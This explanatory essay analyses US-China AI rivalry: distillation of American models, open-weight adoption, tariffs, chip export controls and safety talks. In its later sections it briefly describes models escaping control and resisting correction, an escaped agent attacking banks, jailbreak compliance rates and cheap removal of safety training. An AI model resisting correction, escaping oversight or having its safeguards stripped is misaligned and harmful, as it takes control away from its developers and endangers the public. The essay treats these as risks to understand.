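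The American labs did not agree to this use of their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing models on their output. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

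China rejected the agencies' accusations as unfounded. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete. They were right that the technique is standard. Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, and labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Kratsios objected to doing it covertly and on a large scale to take American technology.

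Distillation can be compared to a carmaker buying a rival's car and taking it apart to learn from it without stealing the blueprints, which is often lawful. The comparison fails when a lab lies about its identity to get a product that the seller refuses to sell it. That deception makes distillation more like theft, although the lab doesn't take a secret file or the model's weights.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it has an interest in the dispute because it competes with Chinese labs and supports export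 controls.

The number of exchanges with Claude does not show how much the Chinese labs gained from them. Of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total. If an average exchange came to 2,000 tokens, the three labs together would have collected about 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 450 times as many, so Claude's answers could not have supplied most of the text from which such a model learns.

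They could still matter a lot near the end of training, when developers use far fewer examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. In a 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

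ByteDance is a possible counterexample. It banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, and its Doubao app had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. But the app's popularity doesn't show how capable its models are, and the ban doesn't prove that every team obeyed it.

This evidence suggests that distillation helped Chinese labs acquire particular skills faster, but nobody appears to have shown that it was the main cause of their progress. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios has suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American labs get better at detecting distillation. If Chinese models fell behind after their developers lost access to American models, that would support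 his view.

A shortcut to particular skills may be enough for some military purposes, even if the resulting systems don't match the best American models. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

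### Technology that leaves China

USTR's categories all concern American technology going to China, so they don't cover American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China later investigated such use for seven months, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, the coding company Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash. They found that it was widespread but hard to track, and concluded that American developers had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

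Here the owner publishes the weights willingly, and the American user gets the whole model. Chinese state support is also easier to document than it is for distillation. The committees cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", along with state investment funds and subsidized computing. A general directive does not prove that officials told any particular lab to publish a model, and the labs have commercial reasons to publish. American companies gain cheap models, but the terms can change. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

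The committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Those that do so by contract are like the American companies that entered joint ventures willingly, except that China does not need to offer them access to its market.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

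These exemptions would not affect most current American use of Chinese models. They would also let foreigners keep querying a restricted Chinese model, which is all that distillation requires. The controls could matter more in future if Chinese labs stop publishing the weights of their best models. A government that wants to license such exports believes it has technology worth protecting, which was not China's position as USTR described it in 2018.

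| Channel | 2018 finding | AI counterpart | Closeness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures and market access | Officials pressed foreign companies for technology | Cloud rules; Apple's use of Alibaba's AI in China | Weak: the leading American labs mostly stay out |
| Licensing | Import rules disadvantaged foreign licensors | Few licences of closed American models to Chinese companies | Very weak |
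| Investment | The state steered Chinese money into American technology firms | American venture capital in Chinese AI companies | Weak: the money flows the other way |
| Theft | The state conducted and supported hacking | Ding's theft of Google's files | Partial: the theft is proven, state direction is not |
| Research collaboration | None; recruitment left for further inquiry | Joint papers and researchers who move | None: mostly voluntary and published |
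| Distillation | None | Chinese labs train on American models' outputs | Partial: no consent, but no stolen files or proven state order |
| Chinese open-weight models | None | American companies adopt Qwen and similar models | None: the technology leaves China |
| Chinese export controls | None | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | None: China is protecting its own technology |

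## Do the remedies of 2018 suit AI, and which AI risks does the comparison leave out?

Tariffs, the main American response to the 2018 report, probably helped persuade China to change some of its laws but did not stop the hacking. They suit AI poorly because so little of it passes through customs, and the US government has relied on export controls for chips instead. Both tools protect a lead over China, and losing that lead is only one of the risks people associate with AI.

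### What the tariffs and WTO cases achieved

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), USTR imposed tariffs in four rounds, at rates from 7.5 to 25 percent, on about $370 billion of imports from China. China retaliated with tariffs on $110 billion of American trade. Most of these duties remain in force.

The WTO complaint about China's licensing rules succeeded without a ruling. In March 2019 China deleted the clauses USTR had objected to, on liability and on the ownership of improvements. The United States suspended the case that June. Having the rules in writing helped, because both sides could see when they were gone. The tariffs were already in force when China made the change, so it is hard to say how much the complaint contributed.

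China won its own WTO case against the tariffs. In September 2020 a panel found that the United States had broken its promises to treat WTO members alike and to keep duties under agreed ceilings. The United States had argued that the tariffs protected public morals, meaning American standards against theft and coercion, but the panel said the United States had not shown how taxing the chosen products served that purpose. The ruling never took effect because the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case after Washington had blocked new appointments.

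China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials to use administrative means to force technology transfer. The Phase One trade agreement, which China and the US signed that same month, goes further. In it China, which had always denied forcing technology transfer, agreed not to use formal demands or informal pressure to obtain it, and not to support acquisitions abroad aimed at technology targeted by its industrial plans.

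Such a promise is hard to check. Phase One also committed China to buy more American goods and services, and the Congressional Research Service could calculate that China bought about 57 percent of what it had promised. There is no similar count of officials who ask for a design in a private meeting.

USTR (2018) reported in a November update that China "has not fundamentally altered" its practices. USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024) found that the tariffs had encouraged China to take steps against forced transfer and to drop some joint venture requirements. But it also found that many of the old practices continued, and that China had become more aggressive, particularly in hacking.

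USTR was judging its own policy, and its evidence that the tariffs caused the improvements is weak. China lifted the ownership cap for electric carmakers in 2018 and for other passenger carmakers in 2022. American pressure may have contributed, but by then Chinese companies were learning to build competitive electric cars without a foreign partner, so the cap was worth less to Beijing. The review notes that China's share of American imports fell from 21.6 percent in 2017 to 13.7 percent in 2023. This shows that the tariffs helped move trade elsewhere, but not that less technology leaked. The studies USTR reviewed generally found a small net loss to the American economy.

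The 2018 tariffs have outlasted the dispute that produced them. A Section 301 action lapses after four years unless businesses that benefit from it ask for it to continue. They did so again this year, and Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that USTR continued the duties on some $50 billion of goods. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in November the administration proposed another 20 percent on Chinese goods, on top of the roughly 25 percent from 2018. This time USTR (2026) cited excess manufacturing capacity, a complaint it made against 14 economies.

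Technology transfer is still part of a separate case. In October 2025, USTR began investigating whether China had kept its Phase One commitments. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) cites China's "apparent failure to comply". China's commerce ministry rejected the charge in February 2026 (Wang, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's May update still treated the outcome as open. China has also opened investigations into American trade barriers, including limits on high-tech exports, and has extended them to December 27 (Xinhua, *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27*, 2026).

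### Why Washington turned to chips

A tariff is a percentage of a price, so it would add nothing to the price of an open-weight model that is free to download. Paid access would also be hard to discourage with a tariff. A 25 percent charge on Kimi K2.5 would have raised its price in January from $1.20 to $1.50 per million tokens, still less than a third of the price of GPT-5.2. Section 301 also lets USTR restrict foreign services, so the agency could act against Chinese companies that sell access to their models online, but it could do nothing about copies that Americans had already downloaded.

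Tariffs could still serve as leverage, as they did before Phase One, but it is unclear what Washington would ask for. In 2019 China had specific legal clauses to delete. Distillation doesn't depend on any Chinese law, and nobody has shown that the state orders it. Phase One's protection of trade secrets probably doesn't cover distillation either, since the answers a lab sends to its customers are hardly secret.

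Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The US Commerce Department can restrict even chips made in Taiwan, because their manufacturers depend on American software and equipment.

The first broad US rules on exporting AI chips to China, in October 2022, set two thresholds. One applied to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other applied to how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It also reached the limit of 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange, so exporting it to China required a licence.

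However, a chip had to reach both thresholds to be restricted. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for China, with most of the computing speed of its best chip at the time but a slower connection. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test.

The government has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to fit the new rules, but it allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for the H200, whose computing performance is more than three times the original limit.

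### Have the chip controls worked?

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at under 20 percent. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far more of theirs to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win state support, but they have little reason to make American policy look effective.

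Luong's comparison of training runs supports them, but it also shows how small a lead a 33-fold advantage in computation gave. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on one index less than two months after GPT-5.2 came out. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Since 33 is roughly five doublings, a Chinese lab relying on better methods alone would need about 40 months at that rate to make up the difference.

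This calculation is crude, because the largest American run produced Grok 4 rather than GPT-5.2, and a single index can miss weaknesses. Methods may also have improved faster since 2024. Still, the gap between 40 months and two is large enough to suggest that Chinese labs made up for their lack of chips in other ways, probably including distillation.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure.

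Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and speed up China's own chip industry. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so it has an interest in this view. China was also trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and has found this difficult. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

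The controls have probably limited China's computing power, and therefore how many experiments its labs can run and how many customers they can serve. There is a weaker case that the controls have preserved a long US lead in the models themselves.

Open weights further limit what the controls can achieve, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek's V3 took 2,048 chips to train. Its 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a single server with eight 96-gigabyte H20 chips, or 768 gigabytes in total, can run it. Serving millions of people would take many more servers. Chinese developers can also use American models with open weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

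In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

### Risks that need no transfer

People who compare AI with the 2018 cases usually use "risk" to mean that America could lose its lead. AI safety researchers mostly worry that a model might make a disastrous mistake in a hospital or a power grid, help a criminal design a weapon, or escape its developers' control. Loss of control, as researchers call it, means that a model pursues goals its developers never intended and resists their attempts to correct it. An American lab's model could cause any of these harms even if the technology never reached China.

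One link between these dangers and technology transfer is that copies may lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic argued when it accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

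That difference is large, but distillation may not be the cause, since DeepSeek may have put less work into safety. Safeguards can also disappear without any copying. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, whichever country it comes from.

Another argument is that every leak leaves the leader less time to be careful. A lab that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, but a lab that is a month ahead cannot. The opposing argument is that fear of leaks makes the race more hostile, so both sides take more risks.

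*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how these two effects can oppose each other. Two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no danger). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

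Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and its expected gain is then also about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected gain is *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as *s* − *d* is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, as long as *s* is no larger than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* exceeds 1.

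With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.75. But if they also double enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375, which is lower than before the controls. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the model, though, a longer lead improves safety only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion.

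An American lab's closest competitor is often another American lab, and keeping China further behind does not slow that competitor down. The extra time would go into safety only if the American labs agreed to use it that way or their government required them to.

### What rivals could share

Fear of technology transfer can also prevent contact that would make both countries safer. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opening to do harm. Two areas looked comparatively suitable for cooperation. One is verification, or ways to check that a rival is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the size of a training run, ideally without seeing the rival's model. The other is shared protocols, such as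 a common procedure for reporting incidents.

Other safety work is harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Jeffrey Ding, who had testified to the Commission in 2019, found a similar problem in a 2024 study of nuclear safety technology. He argued that simple safety devices were easier to share with a rival, while complex ones required close contact between engineers, which could give away sensitive designs. The same know-how leaks through joint ventures.

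American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss the simpler kind of cooperation. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to start a new round. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials say such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably learn the same about the United States.

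US and Chinese economic officials met in New York on September 20 and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation only 12 days before the meeting, so accusations of theft do not necessarily prevent talks. Later that month the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

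Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US-China AI dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before their release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

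A government can warn another about a dangerous AI system without sharing much technology. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab's computers and began breaking into banks, China could tell the US which systems were at risk and how to block the agent, without sending the agent's weights or explaining how the lab had trained it. The warning would still reveal something about what the agent could do. It would also be embarrassing, and a government that expected new sanctions in response might say nothing.

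The talks also depend on trade relations. China's commerce ministry says the September dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This puts AI on the agenda of senior officials who meet regularly, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and the new American duties could begin the same month. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue over tariffs.
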